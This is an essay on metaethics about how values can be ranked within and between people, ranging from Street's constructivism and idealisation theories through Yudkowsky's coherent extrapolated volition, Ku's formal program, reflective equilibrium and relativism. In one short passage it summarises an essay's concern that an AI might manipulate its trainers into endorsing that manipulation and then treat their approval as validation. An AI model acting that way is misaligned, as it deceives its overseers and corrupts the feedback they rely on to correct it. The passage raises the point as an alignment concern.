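Street thinks that what people have reason to do depends on values they could have lacked. But she has claimed that every possible standpoint supports constructivism itself, because her evolutionary argument against realism works from all of them. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, argues that this conflicts with her view that people's reasons for belief also depend on their standpoints.

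The evolutionary argument relies on assumptions about what people ought to believe, including that they should prefer scientific hypotheses that are simpler, clearer and explain more. This is why Street prefers her account of how moral judgements evolved to the hypothesis that evolution tracked moral truth. Guardo imagines Shannon, who does not judge hypotheses in this way and has no other values that commit her to doing so. If reasons for belief depend on a person's standpoint, Shannon may have no reason to prefer Street's account, and the argument would then fail for her. Street could deny that anyone so strange has beliefs at all, but it is hard to see why a person would need a particular standard for assessing scientific hypotheses in order to believe that it is raining.

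Guardo would keep Street's view of reasons for belief and give up the claim that every standpoint supports constructivism. A realist might then say that constructivism is true only from Street's standpoint and need not concern him. Guardo's first answer is that actual realists, unlike Shannon, accept ordinary scientific standards, so the argument still applies to them. The second is that constructivism is a theory about what makes judgements about reasons true, not a judgement about what anyone has reason to do, so its truth doesn't have to be relative to a standpoint. The second answer is better, because a theory can be true even if some people have no reason to believe it.

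### Past and future selves

If a person's values determine his reasons, his reasons change when his values do. Greif develops an objection from this, building on work by Gary Jaeger. Suppose Alex once belonged to the Ku Klux Klan and now deeply regrets it. He had no relevant false beliefs at the time, and he cared about nothing that counted strongly against his racism. On Street's theory, he had no conclusive reason not to join. But if he is right to regret joining, it seems he must have had such a reason.

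Street's account can justify part of what Alex feels, since his present values may give him conclusive reason to wish he had never joined, to apologise and to help the people he harmed. But it can't justify his thought that he ought to have acted differently *then*, which is a large part of regret. Yudkowsky's and Blackburn's accounts can, because they have Alex judge his past by his present standard.

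Greif thinks the same problem prevents people from evaluating who they might become. The objection is weaker here, because a person decides whether to change before changing. If someone offers Alex a pill that would restore his racism, his present values give him a reason to refuse it, even though he would no longer hold them after taking it.

Greif also questions whether Street can distinguish a mistake about one's values from a change in them. Suppose Alex knows that his health matters more to him than smoking, says "To hell with it!" and keeps smoking. He may be underrating his health, or he may have stopped caring about it so much, in which case he is making no mistake. Greif finds nothing in Street's theory that distinguishes these two cases. Alex's outburst doesn't settle which is true, but his later behaviour might. If he hides the cigarettes from his doctor and still saves for his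 projects, he probably hasn't stopped caring. The difference can also be real even if nobody can detect it.

His last objection is that a mistake can change what is right for a person. Suppose the cruel man reasons badly, wrongly concludes that his daughter's trust isn't worth wanting, and gradually stops wanting it. The cruel man would then lose his strongest reason to stop hurting animals. Past mistakes often change what people ought to do. For example, a driver who takes the wrong exit ought to turn round. But the exit is wrong because the driver still wants to reach his original destination, whereas the cruel man has lost the value he would have used to recognise his mistake.

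## Ranking values by what their holders would want on reflection

If the cruel man reasons badly and stops caring about his daughter's trust, his present values may fit together perfectly, and nothing in them shows that he has lost anything. But if he would still want her trust had he reasoned well, his present values fall short of the ones he would have had.

Philosophers call this method idealisation. It starts with a person's present values and adds something she lacks, such as information, imagination, consistency or time to think. The values she would end up with become the standard for the ones she has now, so a value she would keep ranks above one she would drop. The standard is still the holder's own, but it comes from an improved version of her.

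Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls the general view idealising subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, *and because*, she would have a certain attitude towards it after some idealising procedure. A realist can agree that a fully informed person would value kindness, but thinks she would value it because it is valuable.

The people in Carlsmith's examples need different kinds of correction. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. Denny knows that $10,000 given to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, but he will buy a grand piano unless he imagines those lives more vividly. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Alfred lacks information and Denny lacks a vivid picture of what he already knows, but Harriet may lack neither. To remove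 her desire, the procedure has to give priority to her wish to be rid of it.

### Ideal observers and ideal advisors

Firth's ideal observer is a single imaginary judge for everyone. The observer is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal, and perceives everything vividly, according to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss university. The observer's omniscience covers only non-moral facts, because Firth was using the observer's reactions to define the moral ones. An act is wrong if every such observer would disapprove of it. If two such observers could react differently to an act, it would be neither wrong nor right by this test.

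In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a person test her own desires through what he called cognitive psychotherapy. She repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at the times when they bear on her desires, and a desire is rational if it survives this process. For example, a woman who has avoided all dogs since one bit her in childhood might lose her aversion by repeatedly picturing how rarely dogs bite. Brandt wanted the treatment to use only facts and logic, without praise, blame or appeals to authority. Whether a desire survives is therefore a psychological question, and even a desire to be cruel counts as rational if the treatment would not remove it.

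David Lewis gave imagination the main role in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). For Lewis, valuing something means wanting to want it. Harriet desires her colleague's suffering but does not value it, because she does not want to desire it. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it given the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. "We" means the speaker and people with similar dispositions. Lewis accepted that his theory does not guarantee that all human beings have similar dispositions.

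Peter Railton separated the person who reflects from the person who needs advice. On his account, as stated in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025), something is good for a person if a fully rational and informed version of that person would want the actual one to desire it. The separation matters because the two versions need different things. For example, a fully informed traveler doesn't need a guidebook, but she would want her uninformed self to buy one.

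### Why Railton calls this realism

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard for him to digest. An informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids. If the actual Lonnie happens to drink some, feels better and starts to prefer them, the fact that they were good for him helps explain why his desires changed.

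Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, concludes that facts about what is valuable can help cause people's beliefs and actions and also serve as standards for assessing them. Lonnie and everyone he knows could be wrong about what is good for him, so what is good for him doesn't depend on opinion. But it still depends on what an informed Lonnie would want for him, so it lacks the independence from all attitudes that Street requires of realism.

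Railton treats moral rightness separately. Roughly, an act is right if people would rationally approve of it when they had full information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. If animals are among those affected, the cruel man acts wrongly. But Railton accepts that a person may have no reason of his own to do what is morally right, so the cruel man may have no reason to stop even though he is acting wrongly.

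### Extrapolating everyone's wishes

Yudkowsky (2004) wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, on what a very powerful AI should do for humanity, four years before his posts on the meaning of "right". In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains one. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not really help him.

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It should also suppose that people had "grown up farther together", because someone reflecting alone would miss the influence that people have on one another. It should act only on the wishes that converge.

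Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred really wants. That conclusion depends on Fred's wish to be different, so the same reasoning wouldn't exclude a murderous desire in someone who was content with his hatred and would remain so.

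Yudkowsky describes three difficulties in extrapolating what people would want. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolation is, *muddle* is how much a person's wishes contradict one another, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. He thinks the AI should need much stronger agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecake.

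He also warns people not to use such reasoning on their friends. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should accept his answer.

The five accounts differ in whose reflection sets the standard:

| Account | Who reflects | What the procedure adds | What the result determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | An impartial observer | All non-moral facts, vivid perception, impartiality | Which acts are right |
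| Brandt | The person herself | Facts brought repeatedly and vividly to mind | Which desires are rational |
| Lewis | People disposed as the speaker is | Full imaginative acquaintance | What counts as a value for them |
| Railton | An informed version of the person | Full information and rationality | What is good for the actual person |
| Yudkowsky | Humanity as a whole | Knowledge, thought, self-improvement, growing up together | What a powerful AI should do |

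Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, considers people who want to hurt animals. It predicts that few people would get much out of it, and concludes that even a small minority who strongly objected should be able to prevent it. The cruel man's neighbours could then stop him because of how the AI combined everyone's wishes, even if he never came to condemn his own cruelty on reflection.

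The method of combining them can also favour cruelty. Thomas Cederborg found this flaw in a version of the proposal that uses a bargaining scheme suggested by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Everyone's extrapolated self takes part, and if they can't agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people want a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as the future the other 99% want is good. If an empty future is worth 0, the breakdown of talks is worth this much to an ordinary person:

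0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An ordinary person would therefore do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for a promise not to create the hell. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a starting point for bargaining.

### Ku's formal version

June Ku tried to define idealisation precisely enough to write it as a computer program. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) introduces the program, which assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) explains the program's steps.

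The program first looks for the decision algorithm that best fits a brain. Such an algorithm has beliefs, preferences and rules for making choices. To check the fit, we can let the brain run for a moment and then translate its new state into the algorithm's terms, or translate first and then run the algorithm. Both routes must give the same result. Many algorithms might pass this test, so Ku prefers those that compress the brain's behaviour well, have coherent beliefs, pursue their own preferences effectively and explain as much of the brain as possible.

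Next the program works out what the person would value if her decisions better satisfied her own higher-order criteria for what to value and how to decide. It simulates every way she might continue from her present state, each of which leads to some set of values. It then combines these values into a single utility function, giving more weight to continuations that are more likely, that better satisfy her criteria, and that have undergone fewer unrelated changes.

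Finally, it restates each person's values in terms of the things in the world those values are about, and combines everyone's values using a social welfare function, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one ranking.

In the discussion of the outline, a reader asked how to recognise a "distortion" when people may disagree about what is a bias and what is a taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's own higher-order criteria. This definition avoids a fixed list of biases, but it lets a cruel man keep his cruelty if his criteria favour it. Another reader noticed that the first version could rank outcomes but could not compare a middling outcome with an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed to make it rank gambles.

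Nobody could run the full program. Ku said in the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021) that a practical AI would use approximations but would need an accurate idea of what it was approximating. The program makes idealisation more exact. It also makes its value judgements easier to find, because someone has to choose the rule that combines a person's possible futures.

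### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raised a difficulty for every non-realist version of this method. It makes sense to trust someone about the time if she has a good watch and can see it clearly, because her belief is then likely to be correct. A realist can defend reflection in the same way, as a means of finding the moral truth. But if a person's attitudes *make* things valuable, there is no independent truth for reflection to help her find. Non-realists therefore need another reason to prefer the attitudes she would have on reflection to the ones she already has.

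Non-realists can't simply reply that her present attitudes give implausible results. That would assume they already knew which results were correct.

A better reply is that people often desire something under a false description. Someone who drinks a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin never wanted petrol. Sobel similarly argues that subjectivists have their own reason to require accurate information, because it ensures that an attitude concerns the option as it really is. This reply works well for Alfred and the robot, but not for Harriet, who may know exactly what she wants. Carlsmith suspects that idealisation seems more attractive than it should because people confuse it with correcting simple mistakes about means.

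Carlsmith also sympathises with the idea that full information is special because someone who has it has nothing left to learn about the world. But he points out that she could never learn from facts what to want for its own sake, so she may know everything and still be torn between honesty and loyalty.

A non-realist can instead reply that most people want their values to survive reflection. Their own attitudes then give them a reason to reflect, so Enoch's comparison with the watch no longer matters. But this reply covers only people who have this wish, and only the kinds of reflection they favour. Someone could prefer a procedure that locked in her present beliefs and kept her permanently ignorant. Carlsmith adds that a person may have conflicting wishes about how to reflect, and that it is not obvious why those wishes should override her other desires.

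### Can one advisor know every life?

A fully informed advisor would have to know what each of several lives is like from the inside to tell someone which would be best for her. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that one mind may be unable to know this about all of them. An Amish farmer's life may feel as it does partly because he has never known anything else. An advisor who remembered living in a city couldn't experience it in the same way. She might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but she would then have to compare the lives from a perspective that belonged to none of them.

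Connie Rosati made a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). An adviser who could take in so much information would be very different from the person being advised, who might reasonably ask why the adviser's preferences should count.

Carlsmith imagines an extreme case, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light that bounce between microscopic mirrors. He can't explain why in terms that Carlsmith would understand, but says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith doubts that he would have to believe galaxy Joe.

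Defenders of idealisation can settle for an advisor who knows less. Lonnie's advisor needs to know about dehydration but doesn't need to know about every life Lonnie could lead. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one reader suggested idealising in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next, which would keep the advisor recognisable for longer. However, as Ord pointed out to Yudkowsky, a series of approved steps can produce a result that the original person would reject.

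### Two arguments in opposite orders

Even a modest amount of reflection can fail to give a single answer. Suppose one of the man's neighbours is unsure how much farm animals matter. We can represent the weight she gives to an animal's pain, compared with equal human pain, by a number between 0 and 1. She starts at 0.5 and hears two arguments:

- **The argument from suffering:** Pain is bad because of how it feels, whoever feels it. This persuades anyone whose weight is at least 0.4, and raises it to 0.8 if it was lower.
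- **The argument from agreement:** Morality is an agreement among those who can keep agreements, and animals can't. This persuades anyone whose weight is at most 0.6, and lowers it to 0.2 if it was higher.

| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second | After hearing both again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering, then agreement | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Agreement, then suffering | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

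Whichever argument she hears first persuades her, and the other then cannot. In both cases she ends up with the same information and a stable view, and she can explain what she thinks is wrong with the second argument. Averaging the two results gives 0.5, which is where she started and which neither of her later selves accepts.

The order matters only for people who start between 0.4 and 0.6, who are undecided and probably need a standard most. Someone who starts at 0.7 ends at 0.8 either way, and someone who starts at 0.3 ends at 0.2.

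The numbers are invented, but real values often depend on the order of events. Carlsmith describes someone who meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her and starts reading Seneca. A different first meeting might have led him to very different convictions.

Asking which procedure the neighbour would approve of after reflection doesn't help us choose between her later selves, because each self approves of the order that produced it. Carlsmith objects that this test is too easy to pass, since someone who had been brainwashed might also look back on it as the moment she saw the light. Adding further checks leads to a regress, because even if ten copies of a person spend a thousand years thinking about each step, she can still ask what a hundred copies would have concluded.

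Horne (2022) also argues in *Too many cooks* that idealisation produces too many ideal selves to give a person determinate advice. He proposes that people use their own perspective, the only one available to them, to assess what those selves recommend.

Even when a person's ideal selves disagree, they may still agree on some rankings. Carlsmith thinks that none of his remotely plausible ideal selves would devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can call those pursuits mistakes for him. In the example, both of the neighbour's later selves give animals *some* weight, so by either self's standard she would be wrong to ignore their pain completely.

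Carlsmith concludes that people have to choose how much authority to give their imagined selves. A friend was distressed to think that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self and the procedure that led to it. This treats ideal selves as advisors whom people can dismiss. But if people can always dismiss them, idealisation no longer provides a standard that could show their choices to be mistaken.

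### Simulating reflective equilibrium

John Rawls proposed a method of reflection called reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method begins with judgements people make in suitable circumstances, then looks for general principles that fit, explain and extend them. If a principle and a judgement conflict, either may have to change.

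Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned reflective equilibrium into a formal model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). Their simulated agent has a set of commitments and a theory. It adjusts each in turn to raise a score, and stops when it can't raise the score further. The score is a weighted sum of how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how faithful the commitments remain to the original ones. Their simulations showed that the method was consistent and precise enough for a computer to carry out.

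An invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose the neighbour thinks that a dog's pain matters but a fish's doesn't. She could adopt the simple theory that all pain matters and change her mind about fish, or keep both judgements and adopt a more complicated theory:

| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
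| Simple theory | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Complicated theory | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The first set of weights favours the fish and the second does not. Carlsmith asks how anyone could justify such weights when there is no independent right answer. Scientists may favour simple theories because such theories have often turned out to be true, but a non-realist can't give that reason for favouring simplicity in ethics.

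In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023), Andreas Freivogel used the model to study convergence. The process increased agreement between simulated agents who started with different views, but they did not all reach the same result. Freivogel concluded that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one view without justifying every view. The simulated agents reason about small, artificial sets of sentences and agree about which sentences support which, so people in real disputes may well converge less.

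In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) propose a computational version that uses data about human judgements. To allocate donated kidneys, for example, researchers might start with an algorithm that gives priority to healthier patients, then find that it disadvantages poor people, who tend to have more illnesses besides kidney disease. They would revise the principle and retest it until the principles fitted a representative set of people's intuitions.

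This would make hidden assumptions easier to detect and help people apply values they already share. It would not rank those values above other people's, because researchers who used the intuitions of a community that enjoyed cruelty could end up with principles that permitted it. Elijah Millgram is more sceptical of the method in general. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that, for now, we should assume it is usable only for a narrow range of problems.

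### Which changes count as reflection?

We also need to separate reflection from other ways of changing someone's values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false claims or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard its effect as brainwashing, but she knows she would call it insight afterwards.

One test is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince you of anything, his convincing you of egoism is no reason to favor it. But attachment to a hometown fails this test too, since people become attached to whatever town they grew up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The novel, meanwhile, may pass the test, because it works only by making a case for egoism.

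*Legitimate Deliberation*, an essay from November 2025, offers an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, or perhaps a variation on it. It distinguishes between endorsing someone's opinions and thinking that they came from good reasoning. It defines endorsement with a formula:

P₁(x | P₂(x) ∈ [a, b]) ∈ [a, b]

Here P₁ is Alice's probability for a claim x and P₂ is Bob's. If Alice learns that Bob puts the chance of rain between 70% and 80%, and her own estimate then falls in that range, she endorses his estimate. A person can endorse her future self's opinions in the same way.

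A person shouldn't always trust what she will later believe. She may be drunk, exhausted or dreaming at the time, or someone may have manipulated her, and by next year she will probably have forgotten what she ate yesterday. The essay's main concern is an AI that trusts whatever its future training will lead it to believe. Such an AI might manipulate its trainers into approving of the manipulation, then treat their approval as proof that it had acted well.

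The essay therefore proposes "legitimacy" as the ideal for endorsement. It lists dozens of possible marks of legitimate reasoning, including valid logic, credible assumptions, no motive to reach a particular conclusion, and a chance for others to object. It assumes that legitimacy may be as complex as human values, so people and AI systems would have to improve their understanding of it together.

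This adds to the older accounts a way to judge a change of values by how it came about. It gives Fred a reason to distrust a conclusion he reached while drunk, even if he still accepts it when sober. But both orders in the neighbour's case seem legitimate, since nobody deceived her or kept an argument from her. A reader of the essay objected that people also have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, which could lead them to different results. Many of the marks on the list are signs that reasoning is likely to reach the truth, so a non-realist needs another explanation of why they should matter for values.

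### The cruel man's ideal self

Information alone may not change the cruel man, because he already knows what he does to the animals. He might stop enjoying an animal's terror if he felt it as vividly as his own, but he could also imagine it in detail and enjoy it more. If "vivid imagination" means he has to *share* the animal's distress, the procedure adds sympathy to his values, and he can ask why his ideal self should have a trait he doesn't want.

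Lewis and Yudkowsky can both count a cruel man's wish to be kinder against his cruelty, but neither can do so if he is content to be cruel. In the model with two arguments, a man who starts by giving animals no weight still gives them none at the end, whichever argument comes first. Reflection gives him a clearer answer than it gives his undecided neighbour, but she would find his answer horrible.

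His daughter's trust is more promising, but the result depends on where the procedure starts. If we start before he reasoned badly and correct the mistake, he goes on wanting her trust and has a reason to stop. If we start with him as he is now, he no longer wants it, and he may accept that he stopped wanting it because of an error and still not want it back.

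## Ranking values between people who share no starting point

Suppose the cruel man and his neighbour have both reflected as far as they can. Each knows the relevant facts and has coherent values, and no further argument would move either of them. He has no daughter whose trust he might lose, and he still enjoys hurting animals. His neighbour still wants him to stop. She can rank her values above his by her own standard, but he can do the same by his. To show that he has a reason to stop, she would need a standard that he is committed to no matter what else he values.

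### Arguments that every mind would accept

An argument that convinced everyone who understood it would let people who share no starting point rank their values. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky denied that any such argument exists. Minds are physical systems, so if one mind accepts an argument, someone could build another that hears it and disagrees. In his example, a transistor in a machine outputs +3 volts when the machine accepts an argument, and a builder could add a part that switches the output to −3 volts at that moment. Whether an argument compels agreement therefore depends on the mind that hears it. Yudkowsky wanted to discourage the hope that any sufficiently advanced AI would work out the true morality for itself.

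He meant his claim to cover factual arguments too. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every proportion of red balls as equally likely at the start, gives a (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7 chance that the next ball is red. A mind that started with different assumptions could obey the same laws of probability and arrive at 2/7. Removing all of a mind's assumptions wouldn't create a neutral judge, because no argument could persuade what remained.

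*No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* adds the example of a mind that never learns. This mind is certain that a monkey filled an urn by tossing in balls one at a time, each with a 1/4 chance of being red, so after three red draws it still puts the chance of another at 1/4. Logical arguments can also fail to persuade. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts "A" and "If A, then B" but won't accept B. Achilles adds the premise that if both are true, B must be true. The tortoise accepts that too, but still won't accept B.

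Nobody concludes from such cases that there is no fact about what is in the urn. Someone whom no evidence could persuade that the Earth is billions of years old would still be wrong about its age. The cruel man could also be mistaken, even if nobody could persuade him. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore not an objection to realism, although people have cited it as one.

Some readers thought this missed people's actual worry, that no moral argument would persuade every *sane* mind. If sane minds are those that tend to draw true conclusions from many kinds of evidence, they will eventually agree about physics. But an imaginary machine that only wants to make paperclips could be excellent at physics and predict exactly which acts people will call wrong, without caring about any of them. One reader asked why missing the moral truth shouldn't also count as a failure of sanity. A moral realist can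 say it does, but needs other grounds for thinking there is a moral truth to miss.

Factual mistakes also tend to stop people getting what they want, but the man's values don't stop him. A mind that expects the wrong balls will lose its bets, so it does badly by its own standard even if it never realises why. Realists can reply that a false belief about a distant galaxy may do its holder no harm and is still false. The neighbour, though, has no way to show the man his mistake in terms of anything he cares about.

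### Korsgaard's argument from valuing to humanity

Kantian constructivists think the man commits himself to a shared standard by valuing anything at all. Christine Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) runs roughly as follows:

1. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. The man feels like hurting a cat, and he can ask whether that gives him a reason to do it.
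2. To answer, he relies on some description of himself under which he finds his life worth living. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity. Being a mother, a doctor or a gang member can each give someone reasons.
3. He could give up any particular identity, but he needs at least one, because without any he would have no reason to do anything.
4. This need doesn't come from any particular identity. It comes from his humanity, by which Korsgaard means his nature as a reflective creature who needs reasons in order to act.
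5. If he takes any of his reasons seriously, he must therefore value his own humanity.
6. Reasons are public, in that nobody can have reasons that could never count for anyone else. He must therefore value other people's humanity too.

If this works, the man's starting point doesn't matter. Guardo describes the result as a very strong form of intersubjectivity. Some moral judgements would be true from every possible standpoint, but their truth would still depend on standpoints rather than on independent moral facts.

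The conclusion covers only humanity, but the man hurts animals. Korsgaard extended the argument to animals, most fully in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). She argues that when people treat their own pain as mattering, they value themselves as animals and not only as reasoners, which commits them to valuing other animals.

Street denies that merely valuing something commits anyone to so much. She thinks the argument fails when the man steps back from all his identities at once and asks why he should have any. On her view, a question about reasons has an answer only relative to some values, and he has just set all of his aside. His question is like asking whether a tower is taller without saying taller than what. Since it has no answer, he doesn't need to value his humanity to answer it. If he keeps some of his values while he asks, the answer depends on which ones he keeps.

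The step from valuing his own humanity to valuing everyone else's is also doubtful. Korsgaard argues that if a victim cries, "Stop! How would you like it?", the tormentor has to recognise that he is being given a reason and can't hear the words as mere noise. This is true of most people. But the cruel man can understand that the victim has a reason to want him to stop, and still deny that he has any reason to stop.

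In a reply printed in Korsgaard's book, G. A. Cohen imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. His identity gives him obligations just as a decent person's does, including some to do horrible things. Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso has these obligations in a sense, but held that if he reflected far enough, he would discover a deeper obligation to give up his role. Her answer depends on the steps that Street rejects.

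Even if the argument succeeds, it may not settle many practical questions. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, considers two duties that Kantians hope to derive. He thinks it is unclear whether a duty to act only on principles you could will as universal laws requires you to leave a note after denting someone's car, or whether a duty to treat humanity as an end requires you to break one man's arm to save fifty people from death. Still, if the argument establishes any practical conclusions, a ban on torturing creatures for fun should be among them.

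### What an upbringing can supply

Walden looks for something less universal than reason but less personal than values. His character Igor joins a museum queue without weighing the benefits, because he has absorbed a norm and never seriously considers pushing to the front. Walden compares such absorbed patterns, called schemata, to the grammar of a language. Nobody chooses a grammar or can change it at will, and it works only because others share it.

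Walden argues that schemata affect what reasons people have. Suppose Igor lives in a culture of honour and someone insults him. On Street's theory, his wish to keep his honour gives him a reason to demand a duel if a duel is necessary for keeping it. A duel isn't strictly necessary, since he could try to convince everyone that duelling is foolish. But his upbringing has left him unable to take such alternatives seriously. Walden says the challenge is necessary relative to the options that remain, so Igor has a reason to make it.

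A moral upbringing could work in the same way. If people learn to see a wallet as someone else's property, stealing it may never arise as an option, in which case Walden thinks they have no reason to steal it. This would explain how morality can bind people regardless of their particular desires.

It wouldn't have much influence on the cruel man, who plainly considers hurting animals an option. Walden accepts that a strong enough desire can bring an excluded option back, that professional burglars can train themselves out of the usual schema, and that different communities will give their members different reasons. Schemata can also support bad conduct. The same process that keeps one person from stealing gives Igor a reason to fight a duel, and Walden notes that a racist ideology can take hold in this way too. Someone who wants to be rid of it may have to retrain her habits of thought as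 well as change her mind.

### Judgements that hold from many standpoints

Street denies that valuing commits everyone to morality, but she later claimed that constructivism itself, as a conclusion about practical reasons, follows from every standpoint. Guardo objected that some possible believers would have no reason to accept her argument. One of his examples is a person for whom the prospect of severe depression is a good enough reason not to draw a conclusion, however likely it is to be true.

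But even if Street's claim were correct, it wouldn't help the neighbour. Two people can agree that reasons depend on standpoints and still disagree about everything else, so the cruel man could accept constructivism and cite it in his own defence.

Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, starts from Street's theory but treats objectivity as a matter of degree. He counts a moral judgement as more objective the more diverse the standpoints from which it follows. In his example, Louis thinks that nobody has reason to order bluefin tuna, an endangered fish, but Laura orders it. She may not know that the species is endangered, may know but not think of it at the time, or may never have imagined that choosing from a menu could be a moral question. If her own values commit her to being informed, consistent and imaginative, she may have a reason not to order the tuna without realising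 it. Louis's judgement then holds from her standpoint as well as his.

Hopster thinks degrees of objectivity fit how people talk about morality. A 2013 study by Jennifer Cole Wright and colleagues found the same split between topics as Goodwin and Darley did. Participants treated abortion in the first three months as an objective issue in 15% of cases, compared with 60% to 85% for robbing a bank to pay for a holiday. Joshua Knobe and Justin Khoo found that people sometimes say that two speakers disagree about a moral question but that neither has to be wrong. These findings show that Hopster's account matches some ordinary usage, but they don't establish that it is the right account of objectivity.

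On this account, actual people have a good deal to argue about, because hardly anyone is fully informed and coherent. People also share an evolutionary history and many needs, so a critic can often find something in an opponent's own values to appeal to. Hopster thinks the perfectly coherent Caligula would be so unlike anyone we know that our intuitions about him may be worthless.

However, how objective a judgement is depends on which standpoints we count. If we count every possible mind, Yudkowsky's argument suggests that no judgement holds from all of them. If we count only people, "Cruelty to animals is wrong" may be fairly objective now, but its opposite would be more objective if nearly everyone came to enjoy cruelty. Hopster suggests that people with sufficiently bizarre values may not count as *moral* agents. This protects the agreement among moral agents by excluding those who disagree.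 In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky complained of a similar move by people who say that anything that reasons differently is "by definition" not a mind.

Hopster concedes that two fully coherent people could hold opposing values with no ultimate ground for deciding between them, and he calls this the tragic dimension of moral conflict. The neighbour and the man are in that position. Her judgement may hold from almost every other human standpoint, but it gives him a reason only if it also holds from his.

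### The relativist answer

Relativists accept that there may be no such ground, and hold that a ranking of values is correct only relative to some standpoint. *Styles of Moral Relativism* traces their various theories to the idea that morality is at least partly the product of a shared way of life. In a famous story from Herodotus, the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, and asked some Indians who did eat their dead what would persuade them to burn the bodies. Both groups were horrified. But both wanted to honour their parents, so people with different customs can still share their deepest values.

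Gilbert Harman, who devised the case of the burning cat, defended a stricter version in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975). He thought that moralities rest on implicit agreements, and that saying someone *ought* not to do something implies that he has reasons not to, based on motives he shares with the speaker. Harman imagined a contented employee of a criminal gang called Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting its members and despising everyone else, and who is sent to kill a bank manager. Harman found it odd to say that this man ought not to do it, since the man has no motive that would give him a reason to refuse. But he didn't find it odd to call the man a criminal and an enemy whom people should hunt down.

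On Harman's view, the neighbour can call the cruel man vicious and act to stop him, but if he really shares none of the relevant motives, she can't properly say that he ought to stop. This seems too strict about the word "ought", since plenty of people would say it of both men without feeling they had misused the word. Still, Harman's distinction shows that although she can condemn the man, she can't claim he is ignoring a reason of his own.

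Harman compared moral standpoints with frames of reference in physics. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the platform, and neither frame is uniquely correct. Street makes a similar comparison in answer to Paul Boghossian, who argues that a defensible relativism about all reasons is surprisingly hard to state. Einstein showed that the time order of some events depends on the frame of reference, but people can still be wrong about whether dinosaurs came before humans. Street thinks people can likewise be wrong about their reasons. The comparison explains how relativism can leave room for mistakes. But dinosaurs came before humans in every frame of reference, and the comparison doesn't show that any moral judgement likewise holds from every standpoint.

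According to Guardo, Street also denies that speakers secretly refer to their own standpoints. If I say, "Your need for help is a reason for me to help you," the realist and the relativist can agree about what I said. They disagree about how to assess it, because the relativist thinks we must specify a standpoint before the claim can be true or false.

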